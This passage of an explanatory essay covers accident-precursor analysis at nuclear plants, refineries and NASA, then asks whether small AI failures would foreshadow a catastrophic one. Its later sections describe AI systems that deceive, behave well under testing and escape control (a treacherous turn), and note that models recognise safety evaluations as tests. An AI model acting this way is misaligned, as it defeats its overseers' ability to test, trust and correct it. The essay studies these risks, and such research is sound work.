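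The corroded lid therefore made the start of an accident more likely, and the other faults made it less likely that the plant could cope. The NRC analysed the faults together, although they were discovered on different dates, and put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000. If 170 plants had the same faults, we would expect about one damaged core. Analysing each fault separately, and assuming that everything else worked, would have given a much lower probability.

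Significant precursors have become much rarer:

| Period | Significant precursors, excluding Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 |
| 2010–2023 | 0 |

Sattison warns against reading overall trends in risk from these reports, because the analysts changed their criteria and models so often. The NRC says that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have overstated the risk from some events. It also thinks that early screening missed many lesser precursors, because analysts ignored the failure of a safety system if a duplicate still worked. But the fall from 41 to none is so large that changes in method are unlikely to explain all of it.

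### The programme today

The NRC published the programme's latest results on 16 June 2026 in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The same day's Federal Register (2026) reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had met the criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in the 2025 fiscal year. Significant precursors count as abnormal occurrences, so there were apparently none that year.

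The numbers have become small. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) identified ten precursors for the year before, when 24 of 165 reports needed analysis. One of the ten, a failed diesel generator, came from an inspection instead of a report, so even this system depends partly on inspectors finding what the reports leave out.

From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65% of the total risk. Precursors therefore have something like the heavy tail of accidents, and a regulator who tracked only the number of precursors would miss that a few of them carry most of the risk.

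Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors of any kind and takes this as a sign that the NRC's oversight remains effective. This is fairly weak evidence about the total risk, since one more or one fewer large event in the decade would have greatly changed that total. The report also lists 16 precursors involving emergency diesel generators in three years, matching the highest number on record, although the trend over the whole decade was not significant.

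### Double counting and other objections

Critics attacked the 1982 estimate as soon as it appeared. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the plant operators' organization, concluded it was thirty times too high. Its reviewers thought the event trees were too crude and made too little allowance for crews improvising. These were reasonable complaints, but the institute also included operating time up to 1982 but not the precursors from 1979 to 1982, which was bound to lower the rate. It also allowed for repairs made after the accidents, so its figure described the repaired plants rather than those of the 1970s. After considering the reviews, the study's analysts lowered their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 in 1,000.

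A more lasting objection is that the method can count the same risk twice. In the invented example, 100 reactors lose feedwater 200 times in ten years, and each loss has a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in core damage, which adds up to 0.004. One can also start from the pumps, which are broken one-thousandth of the time, or for one reactor-year out of the 1,000. In that reactor-year we would expect 0.2 losses of feedwater, each with a 1 in 50 chance of core damage, which again gives 0.004. Both sums describe the same accidents, in which feedwater fails while the pumps are broken. An analyst who counts both the losses of feedwater and the broken pumps gets 0.008, twice the correct figure.

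The NRC's higher threshold for upsets removes this duplication, since an ordinary loss of feedwater no longer counts. Its analysts also check that maintenance time isn't counted twice. A model already allows for the time a backup generator normally spends under maintenance, about 32 hours in three months in one of the NRC's examples. If one generator is broken for those three months and the other is under maintenance for 15 hours, the model already covers the overlap, and counting it separately would exaggerate the risk.

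Statisticians have proposed other estimators to reduce the bias. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, tested several in a simulation, where they could set the true accident rate and measure how far each estimator missed it. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three alternatives, one of them Bier's, on American precursors from 1990 to 1993. Because nobody knows the true rate for real reactors, this comparison can show how much the estimators disagree but not which is right. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, instead developed a Bayesian method that combines a prior with information from the precursors.

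However, no estimator can correct for a bad event tree. Minogue pointed out that estimates become less reliable further along the tree because they depend more on calculation and less on observation. Core damage is at the far end, so he considered its frequency the programme's least reliable result, although it was the best known. Data were sparse even near the start of the tree. The first study used only eight events to estimate how often auxiliary feedwater fails.

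Operators' mistakes are especially hard to represent in an event tree. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, as another did at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The NRC scores the 1977 event at only 1 in 1,000. That may be fair, since the crew dealt with it, but a much higher score would be defensible if other crews were likely to misread their instruments. Minogue acknowledged that risk assessments did not model such errors well.

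The total leaves out some events. For 1990, the analysts scored 28 precursors and set aside 53 other events as potentially significant but impractical to analyse. Omitting them lowers the estimate, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel the overestimate from double counting.

According to the preface to the first study, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. That range is about as wide as the one a statistician gets from a single accident and no precursors. Precursors had added a great deal of information about how reactors fail, but much less about how often their cores melt.

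### What the estimates are good for

Minogue thought the programme was most reliable for identifying the dangerous kinds of event. Critics disputed the absolute scores, but he considered the 52 highest-scoring precursors a reasonably defensible list of the most serious events among the 19,400 reports. Regulators could act on such a list without agreeing on a melt rate. For instance, 38% of the 52 events involved human error. He named looking for accident sequences that the risk assessments had missed as the second use, and estimating the melt rate as the third.

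We can also roughly check the melt rate against later experience. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without another core melt. At the rate estimated for the 1970s, we would expect about ten melts, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 30,000. At the rate estimated for 1980 and 1981, we would expect 0.7, and the chance of none would be nearly one in two. So the first rate clearly did not continue. We can't tell from the record whether reactors became safer or the first estimate was too high. The record is also consistent with rates far below the second estimate.

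Because the estimator adds up precursors, an industry first needs a nearly complete count of them before it can estimate a probability. If operators can hide events without penalty, the sum will be too small, and a fall in the total may only mean that they are hiding more. Sattison therefore thought that a programme must overcome companies' fear of repercussions and their wish to protect proprietary information. He also wanted the reporting rules to stay the same, so that a change in the count reflects a change in the plants.

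Estimating a probability also requires knowing the exposure, such as the total number of years that reactors have run. Without it, ten precursors could come from a dangerous industry or a very large one. Regulators can count reactor-years easily because they license every reactor and know when it runs.

Each score also requires a model of the further steps that would have turned the precursor into an accident. For reactors, engineers had WASH-1400's event and fault trees and thousands of tests of pumps, valves and generators. Without such a model, officials can still fix the weaknesses a precursor exposes, as South Korea did after MERS, but they can't say whether its chance of becoming a catastrophe was one in ten or one in a million.

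Finally, the designs must stay similar long enough for a record to build up. The first study could pool its reports because nearly all American plants used one of two basic reactor types and ran for decades. Even so, Sattison describes a constant compromise between modeling a single plant, which leaves too few events to work from, and modeling all plants together, which hides their differences. Repairs cause a smaller version of the same problem, because each improvement makes the earlier scores a poorer guide to the future.

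## When do small incidents mislead?

In hindsight, the precursors of the 1970s gave good reason to worry about American reactors, but small incidents have been worse guides elsewhere. At an oil refinery in Texas, managers saw the rate of minor injuries fall while the equipment became more likely to cause an explosion. At NASA, managers knew that hot gas had damaged seals on the space shuttle, but they were reassured because the seals had held.

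### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, published a ratio that influenced workplace safety for decades. By his count, for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many inferred that preventing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

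The ratio implies that the conditional probability of a major injury, given an accident, is 1 in 330. The NRC scores each precursor separately, but managers who rely on the triangle apply the same probability to every accident, whether a worker has dropped a hammer or released a cloud of gas.

Later data support a looser version of the idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) examined more than 25,000 American mining sites and found that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death. But the ratio of injuries to deaths isn't fixed. From the early 1990s to the mid-2010s, the rate of recorded injuries in American private industry fell by roughly two-thirds, while the rate of deaths at work fell by only about a third. Companies may have become less willing to record minor injuries, which would explain some of the difference.

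The triangle works best when the same kind of event can be minor or fatal by chance. A worker who slips on a ladder may bruise an elbow or break his neck, so preventing slips prevents both. Explosions have other causes. Suppose a plant has 98 injuries a year from falls and 2 from leaks of flammable gas. A safety campaign then halves the injuries from falls, while corrosion doubles the injuries from leaks. The plant now has 49 + 4 = 53 injuries a year, a drop of 47%, but its risk of an explosion has roughly doubled.

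### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

In July 2004 managers at BP's refinery in Texas City reported their "best ever" injury rate. On 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators who were restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid poured out of the stack, formed a cloud of vapour and caught fire near trailers full of people.

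BP's managers tracked personal safety, which mostly concerns falls, vehicles and tools. They paid much less attention to process safety, the control of dangerous materials, which was getting worse at the Texas City refinery. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and caused a $30 million fire. Accidents killed three workers that year, but a few deaths hardly change a rate that counts every recordable injury. BP's executives considered intervening at the refinery but decided not to because the injury rate had improved.

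BP did have precursors of the right kind. The drum and stack had been involved in eight earlier incidents. The refinery investigated only two of them as safety incidents and left three out of its databases. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and the operators didn't report it. Consultants who surveyed the workforce in late 2004 found an exceptional fear of catastrophe, and workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts". Eight days before the explosion, the refinery warned in its own safety plan that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

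Federal inspectors relied on the same misleading number, the injury rate, and concentrated on workplaces where it was high. The Oil & Gas Journal article *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that inspectors had made only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

On 20 April 2010 a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people. Managers from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. A few hours before the explosion, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. The pressure readings suggested a leak, but the crew explained them away and accepted the test.

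Seven years without a serious injury was hardly any evidence about whether the cement in a new well had set properly, though it may well have been an achievement. Transocean nevertheless called 2010 its best year ever for safety when it justified its executives' bonuses. The misread pressure test and earlier cases in which oil or gas had unexpectedly entered a well were far better indicators of the danger than the injury record.

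### Near misses as good news

People can look at the right event and still draw the wrong conclusion. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examines near misses in which chance helped avert a failure. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed.

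In a second experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same data on failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. This suggests that information about near misses can make people more willing to take risks even when it should barely change their willingness.

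Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about rovers and hears that three survived storms has some reason to think storms are survivable. By Laplace's rule, the estimated chance of failure falls from one in two to one in five. But if the person already knows that 40 of 100 rovers failed in storms, three more survivals lower the estimate only from 40% to 39%, which should seldom change a decision. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating could explain their results, but argued instead that near misses had made the storm feel less dangerous.

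The effect also depends on how people think about the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks after a near miss if they thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions if they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. A safety department can therefore do some good just by describing what an incident nearly led to.

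### Challenger

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On 28 January 1986, gas escaped through one of these joints on Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 12% on the risk of loss per flight. Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 and its working engineers at about 1 in 100. The flight record was consistent with both estimates and with a much higher risk than either.

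Engineers had much better evidence than the count of safe flights. They had inspected the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights and found that hot gas had damaged O-rings in these joints on seven flights. On one flight the gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way to the centre of its cross-section, which NASA described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the O-rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

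The damage looks alarming if we treat it as the NRC treats a precursor. Suppose, with invented starting numbers, that the designers had expected gas to damage a seal on one flight in 1,000, and a damaged seal to give way one time in nine. Their estimated risk would have been one shuttle lost in 9,000 flights. Damage on seven flights out of 23 raises the chance of damage to 30%. The chance that a damaged seal gives way can stay at one in nine, which is what Laplace's rule gives after damaged seals have held on seven flights. The estimated risk is now 30% × 1/9, or about one loss in 30 flights, which is 300 times the original estimate even though all seven flights landed safely.

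The forecast for the launch was 31°F, and the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. In a three-hour teleconference with NASA the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, also warned about the cold and recommended waiting. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation.

The engineers had weakened their case by looking mainly at the flights with damage. Those launches were at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. A University of Waterloo teaching handout uses the case to warn students against judging a trend from part of the data. The flights without damage are also part of the exposure, and a pattern appears when they are included. All four launches below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would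 all be among the seven with damage would be only about 1 in 250.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley fitted a curve to all 23 flights. They estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have lowered this to about 2%. Even the lower figure is 2,000 times the risk that NASA's managers claimed.

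The 13% is only a rough estimate, because it comes from extending a curve 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest flight on record. In a student exercise with the same kind of model, Jackson found that the number of damaged O-rings in such cold could plausibly be anything from one to all six. But the managers didn't need a precise figure. The damage had been worse in the cold, no earlier launch had been anywhere near as cold as this one, and a delay would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

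IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to this sort of calculation, called probabilistic risk analysis, contributed to the accident. It quotes the agency's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything." NASA became more open to the method after the accident, and in 1988 it invited an outside researcher to study parts of the shuttle. Her paper in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that she chose the heat-resistant tiles because astronauts and the head of the mission-safety office were worried about them.

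Concerns about the space shuttle's heat protection were justified. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many flights, and managers came to regard it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a piece of foam broke a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing, which was part of the heat shield, and the shuttle disintegrated on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. NASA had repeated its earlier mistake even though it had the 1986 Challenger disaster to learn from.

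### The warning from Davis-Besse

Thiokol's engineers were able to warn the people who could postpone the Challenger launch, but the engineers who understood the danger before the Three Mile Island accident could not get a warning to the plant's operators.

Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse when the relief valve stuck open on 24 September 1977. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls that the trouble began almost exactly as it later did at Three Mile Island. A steam generator lost its feedwater, so the reactor's coolant heated up, expanded and forced the valve open. Coolant kept escaping, but the water level reading rose because steam was forming in the system and pushing water past the gauge. The operators had learned never to let the system fill completely, so they shut off the emergency pumps.

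After about twenty minutes the operators realized that the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it. In the NRC's later analysis, the core would have been damaged only if they had failed to close that second valve. They were also lucky that the reactor was at low power, because it had much less heat to remove. Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, put it at about 9% power in testimony kept in the NRC's files. The reactor at Three Mile Island, also designed by Babcock & Wilcox, was running at nearly full power, and its operators left the valve open for more than two hours.

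Kelly saw the problem and discussed it with a colleague, Bert Dunn, who confirmed this in a deposition held by the NRC. On 1 November 1977 Kelly wrote a memo proposing that the company advise its customers. According to *A Little Background*, a newsletter by the commentator Devanney, the department that trained operators rejected the idea, and one of its staff replied that the operators had done the right thing because everything had come out fine. Dillon and Tinsley found the same reasoning in their experiments.

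Dunn, who led the analysis of emergency cooling, tried again in February 1978 with a stronger memo, warning that the same events at full power might well have damaged the core. Other managers worried that his proposed instructions could cause different problems, and nobody settled the question. Babcock & Wilcox had still not sent the instructions to Three Mile Island when the accident happened there in March 1979.

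Transocean had a similar chance to learn before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In December 2009, one of its crews in the North Sea accepted the result of a pressure test, began replacing the heavy mud in the well with seawater, and had to shut the well quickly when oil and gas began to flow. The company prepared a presentation and a notice about the incident. According to the presidential commission on the Gulf spill, neither reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew, who were doing much the same thing four months later. Transocean replied that the two operations were too different for the notice to have helped, but the commission disagreed.

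### Learning the odds from experience

Operators and managers learn about risk mostly from what has happened to them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied how learning from experience affects choices by giving 100 students a series of gambles for small sums. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice for real money.

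| Gamble and certain alternative | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |

The first gamble is closest to a safety decision, because accepting the certain loss is like taking a precaution. Most of the students who read the odds accepted that loss, while most of those who learned by sampling risked the larger one. Across all the problems, people who sampled behaved as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted.

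The median student clicked only 15 times in total before choosing, and 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. We should expect this from small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of loss, the average is two losses, but about 392 people will see one or none and only about 323 will see three or more. Recent draws also influenced the students more than earlier ones, and a rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

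Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the small samples explain almost all of the difference between the two groups. When they reanalysed the choices using the frequencies each student had actually seen, the difference nearly disappeared. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates very closely matched what the students had seen, so the students had judged their evidence accurately but had too little of it.

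Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people give rare events too little weight even apart from sampling error. Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that people who decide from a description also know the true probabilities, while those who decide from experience have only a sample.

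The most thorough review supports a position between these views. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Learning about the options from experience rather than from a description changed people's choices by 9.7 percentage points on average, much less than in the original experiment. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and close to zero when both were risky. Small samples were its largest cause, but some of it remained when people had seen the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

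These games were played for small sums, and a "rare" event in them could have a 20% chance, so they are only weak evidence about how engineers think. But the statistical part of the effect should be stronger for real catastrophes. If each refinery of a certain type explodes once in 1,000 years on average, 97% of people who work at one for 30 years will never see an explosion there. They will conclude from experience that the refinery is safe, and most of them will be wrong about the risk without having made any error of judgment. Pooling the records of many plants, as the precursor programme does, gives them a larger sample than they could collect themselves.

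### What better analysis could repair

Fixing some of these failures required little more than better use of existing information. BP already counted its leaks, and NASA already had the temperatures of the undamaged flights. Since the Texas City explosion, companies have developed and tracked better safety indicators, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*. They could do this because engineers knew how a leak leads to an explosion. If nobody knows how a catastrophe would begin, analysts can't tell which small incidents to count.

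Better statistics could also have shown Thiokol's engineers how strongly cold was associated with damage, but they needed a test, not an analysis of past flights, to establish how an O-ring behaves at 31°F. Feynman showed at a public hearing that a piece of O-ring rubber lost its springiness in ice water, and anyone could have run the same test before the launch. For parts that fit in a laboratory, such tests can make up for a gap in the record of precursors.

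Better analysis helps much less when managers ignore warnings or never receive them. Kelly and Dunn analysed the Davis-Besse incident correctly within months, but a more exact probability would not have given them the authority to change another department's instructions. According to BP's own safety plan, refinery staff left some incidents unreported because they feared the consequences, and better analysis would not have removed that fear. The remedies are legal and organizational. Governments can require companies to report incidents, protect the people who report them, and give an outside body the power to act on what it learns.

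Even a regulator with such powers would have to decide which warnings to believe. Kelly's memo is famous because an accident followed, and the files at Babcock & Wilcox and NASA presumably contain many warnings about dangers that never led to an accident.

No method can find a warning of a catastrophe in incidents that share none of its steps. At Texas City, even a complete record of bruises and sprains would have revealed almost nothing about the danger in the tower. If a technology's worst failure has no smaller versions, its incident record will look the same whether the danger is large or absent.

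## Would small AI failures resemble a catastrophic one?

Leaks at a refinery are evidence about explosions because explosions begin with leaks. Researchers disagree about whether the worst AI failures also have smaller precursors. They disagree most about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended and people can no longer stop or correct it. If weaker systems fail in similar ways, regulators could learn from those failures much as the NRC learned from broken pumps.

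### The first critical try

The best-known case against relying on small failures comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he did not claim that making very capable AI safe was impossible for people with 100 years and unlimited retries. He expected them to have neither, and to need a working solution on the "first critical try", the first attempt whose failure would rule out another. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, made the case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs roughly as follows:

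1. Developers may one day build an AI system that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If that system's goals conflict with human survival, nobody will be around to correct the mistake.
3. Until then, every system that people test will be one that could not have overpowered them.
4. Safety methods that work on systems too weak to take over may fail on one that is strong enough.
5. The first full test of those methods is therefore one that people can't afford to fail.

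The argument depends mainly on step 4. Few people would deny that the methods may fail, but Yudkowsky and Soares need the stronger claim that the methods probably will fail, because they think disaster is likely. One reason to believe this claim is that a weak system never has a real opportunity to take over, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears safe during training and reveals different priorities once it is capable enough.

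Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), with examples from engineering and war. NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it should have entered orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but its tests on Earth could not reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity.

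The example shows that lessons can fail to carry over even in a mature field, but not how often this happens. Viking 1, another of Yudkowsky's examples, was also out of reach for repairs, yet it worked on Mars for six years before a faulty software update misdirected its antenna. He also discusses the Maginot Line, the French forts that Germany bypassed in 1940. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one reader noted that Germany also had only one shot, and its plan worked. Another objected that the essay could not settle how much learning carries over from weaker AI systems to stronger ones.

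### What weaker systems can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he argues that people can learn a great deal before it. Researchers can build toy models of the failures they fear and study deception in systems that are not yet dangerous.

He also doubts that a system could conceal its abilities while waiting for a chance to act. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which works against any system that holds back. So he expects a series of increasingly capable systems, some of which could help with safety research before any could easily overpower humanity.

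Readers discussing *Irretrievability* quote two other researchers on related points. Sam Marks thinks AI systems may behave deceptively before they can do so competently, which would give people some chances to try again. Joe Carlsmith suggests that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over. Such a failed attempt would be a precursor in the same sense as a stuck valve, and far more informative than even a large number of chatbot errors.

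Yudkowsky's defenders answered in 2026 that everyone expects people to learn something, and that the question is whether they will learn enough. One compared the critics to someone who, when a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, replies that selling paintings is a way to earn money. *AGI Ruin* itself acknowledges that weaker systems can supply "all sorts of information". Several participants eventually agreed that the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still be true of strong ones.

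Nobody knows how to measure in advance how closely small AI failures would resemble a catastrophic one. When a critic called their disagreement an empirical question, Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he doubted anyone could test it before the "mission-critical stage". If he is right, the lack of evidence also makes it hard to justify great confidence in his pessimism.

Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving the safety problem, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" and the scientific problem only somewhat harder. Babcock & Wilcox's engineers understood the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but the company sent no instructions to Three Mile Island. AI researchers could likewise understand a precursor without anyone acting on it.

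### Would there be time to correct mistakes?

Gradual progress helps only if it is slow enough for people to respond. Christiano expects AI systems to improve without sudden jumps, but he also thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognizable within years, perhaps months. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that even if progress is continuous, people still have to generalize from failures they can study to failures that kill them. In Yudkowsky's example, the German army crossed the border one battalion after another, but France had no time to rebuild its forts between the first battalion and the last.

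In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect far more time to catch failures. They argue that turning AI methods into products is slower than inventing them, and that adoption is slower still. Adoption can take decades because organizations have to change how they work, and they move most cautiously where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to have performed reliably in less critical jobs before anyone lets it make consequential decisions, so failures would show up early, while they were still small. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem for developers to work on both before and after release.

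They dispute step 1 as well as step 4, because they distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. The reply is strong for hospitals, banks and power plants, where someone must decide to hand over control. It is weaker against a system that behaves well in minor jobs in order to get major ones, since its record would look the same as a trustworthy system's. Slow adoption by customers would also do little to contain a system that escaped control while its developer was still testing it or using it for research.

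### Cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control

The case that small failures would resemble a catastrophic one is strongest for cyberattacks. A criminal who wants to steal a hospital's data and a government that wants to shut down a power grid both have to find a weakness, get into a network and spread through it. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and disrupted British hospitals, until a researcher accidentally found a way to stop it. Just over six weeks later, another program, NotPetya, used the same flaw and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. Companies that had installed Microsoft's fix after WannaCry had blocked one of the ways NotPetya spread.

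Attacks by AI systems would probably leave similar evidence, such as signs of how they got in and how fast they spread. But shutting down a grid also requires control of physical equipment, which ordinary data theft doesn't involve. Analysts could therefore use counts of common intrusions to estimate the first branches of an event tree, but would have to rely on judgment for the last ones.

A failed biological attack may leave no record. In 1993 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, apparently because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. The authorities learned what had happened only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. If someone used an AI model to plan such an attack today and failed in the laboratory, the only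 trace might be the conversation on the developer's servers, and health officials might not notice any attack until one succeeded.

A deceptive AI system could behave well until it has a real chance to escape control, so passing tests is good evidence of safety only if such a system would be bad at passing them. If it gives itself away in one test out of 1,000 on average, it has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and a clean record favours the hypothesis that a system is safe by about 2.7 to 1. If it gives itself away only once in a million tests, the same record favours safety by just 1.001 to 1.

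The order of events that Marks describes is therefore very important. If the tendency to deceive appears before the skill to do it well, developers should have a period when they can catch clumsy attempts. If both appear in the same new model, there may be no such period. Developers can also respond badly to a clumsy attempt by training the model until the visible signs disappear but the tendency remains.

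Developers can run the same model thousands of times and stage false opportunities for it to escape, whereas reactor operators could not melt a core repeatedly to study what happened. But these tests work only if the model can't tell a staged opportunity from a real one, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) says that models can generally recognize safety evaluations as tests. One reader of *Irretrievability* hoped instead for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which might expose a dangerous plan before the model acted on it.

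### Forecasting answers too rare to see

Researchers have started to estimate how often a model will show a behaviour before anyone sees an example, provided testers can define and recognize that behaviour. They need these estimates because companies test a model on far fewer queries than its users will send. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would include about 100.

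*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring how close the model comes to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. The elicitation probability is the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour on a single try. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, even though one try would almost certainly show a refusal.

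A single test often misses a language model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers had it choose words at random according to their probabilities, and tried each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once.

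Jones and colleagues then ask how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are positive constants. To estimate the constants, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). The highest scores should then lie close to a straight line when plotted against log n, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect this shape.

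Here is an invented example in which each tenfold increase in queries halves −log Q(n):

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would very likely see no harmful answer and might conclude that the model was safe. But by the forecast, a million users could expect to find a query that produces a harmful answer about a third of the time.

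A model can also be risky even when each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 users each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance that at least one user gets a harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another AI model wrote 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from small samples of queries and compared them with the results from larger samples. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main test, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were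 too low 72% of the time.

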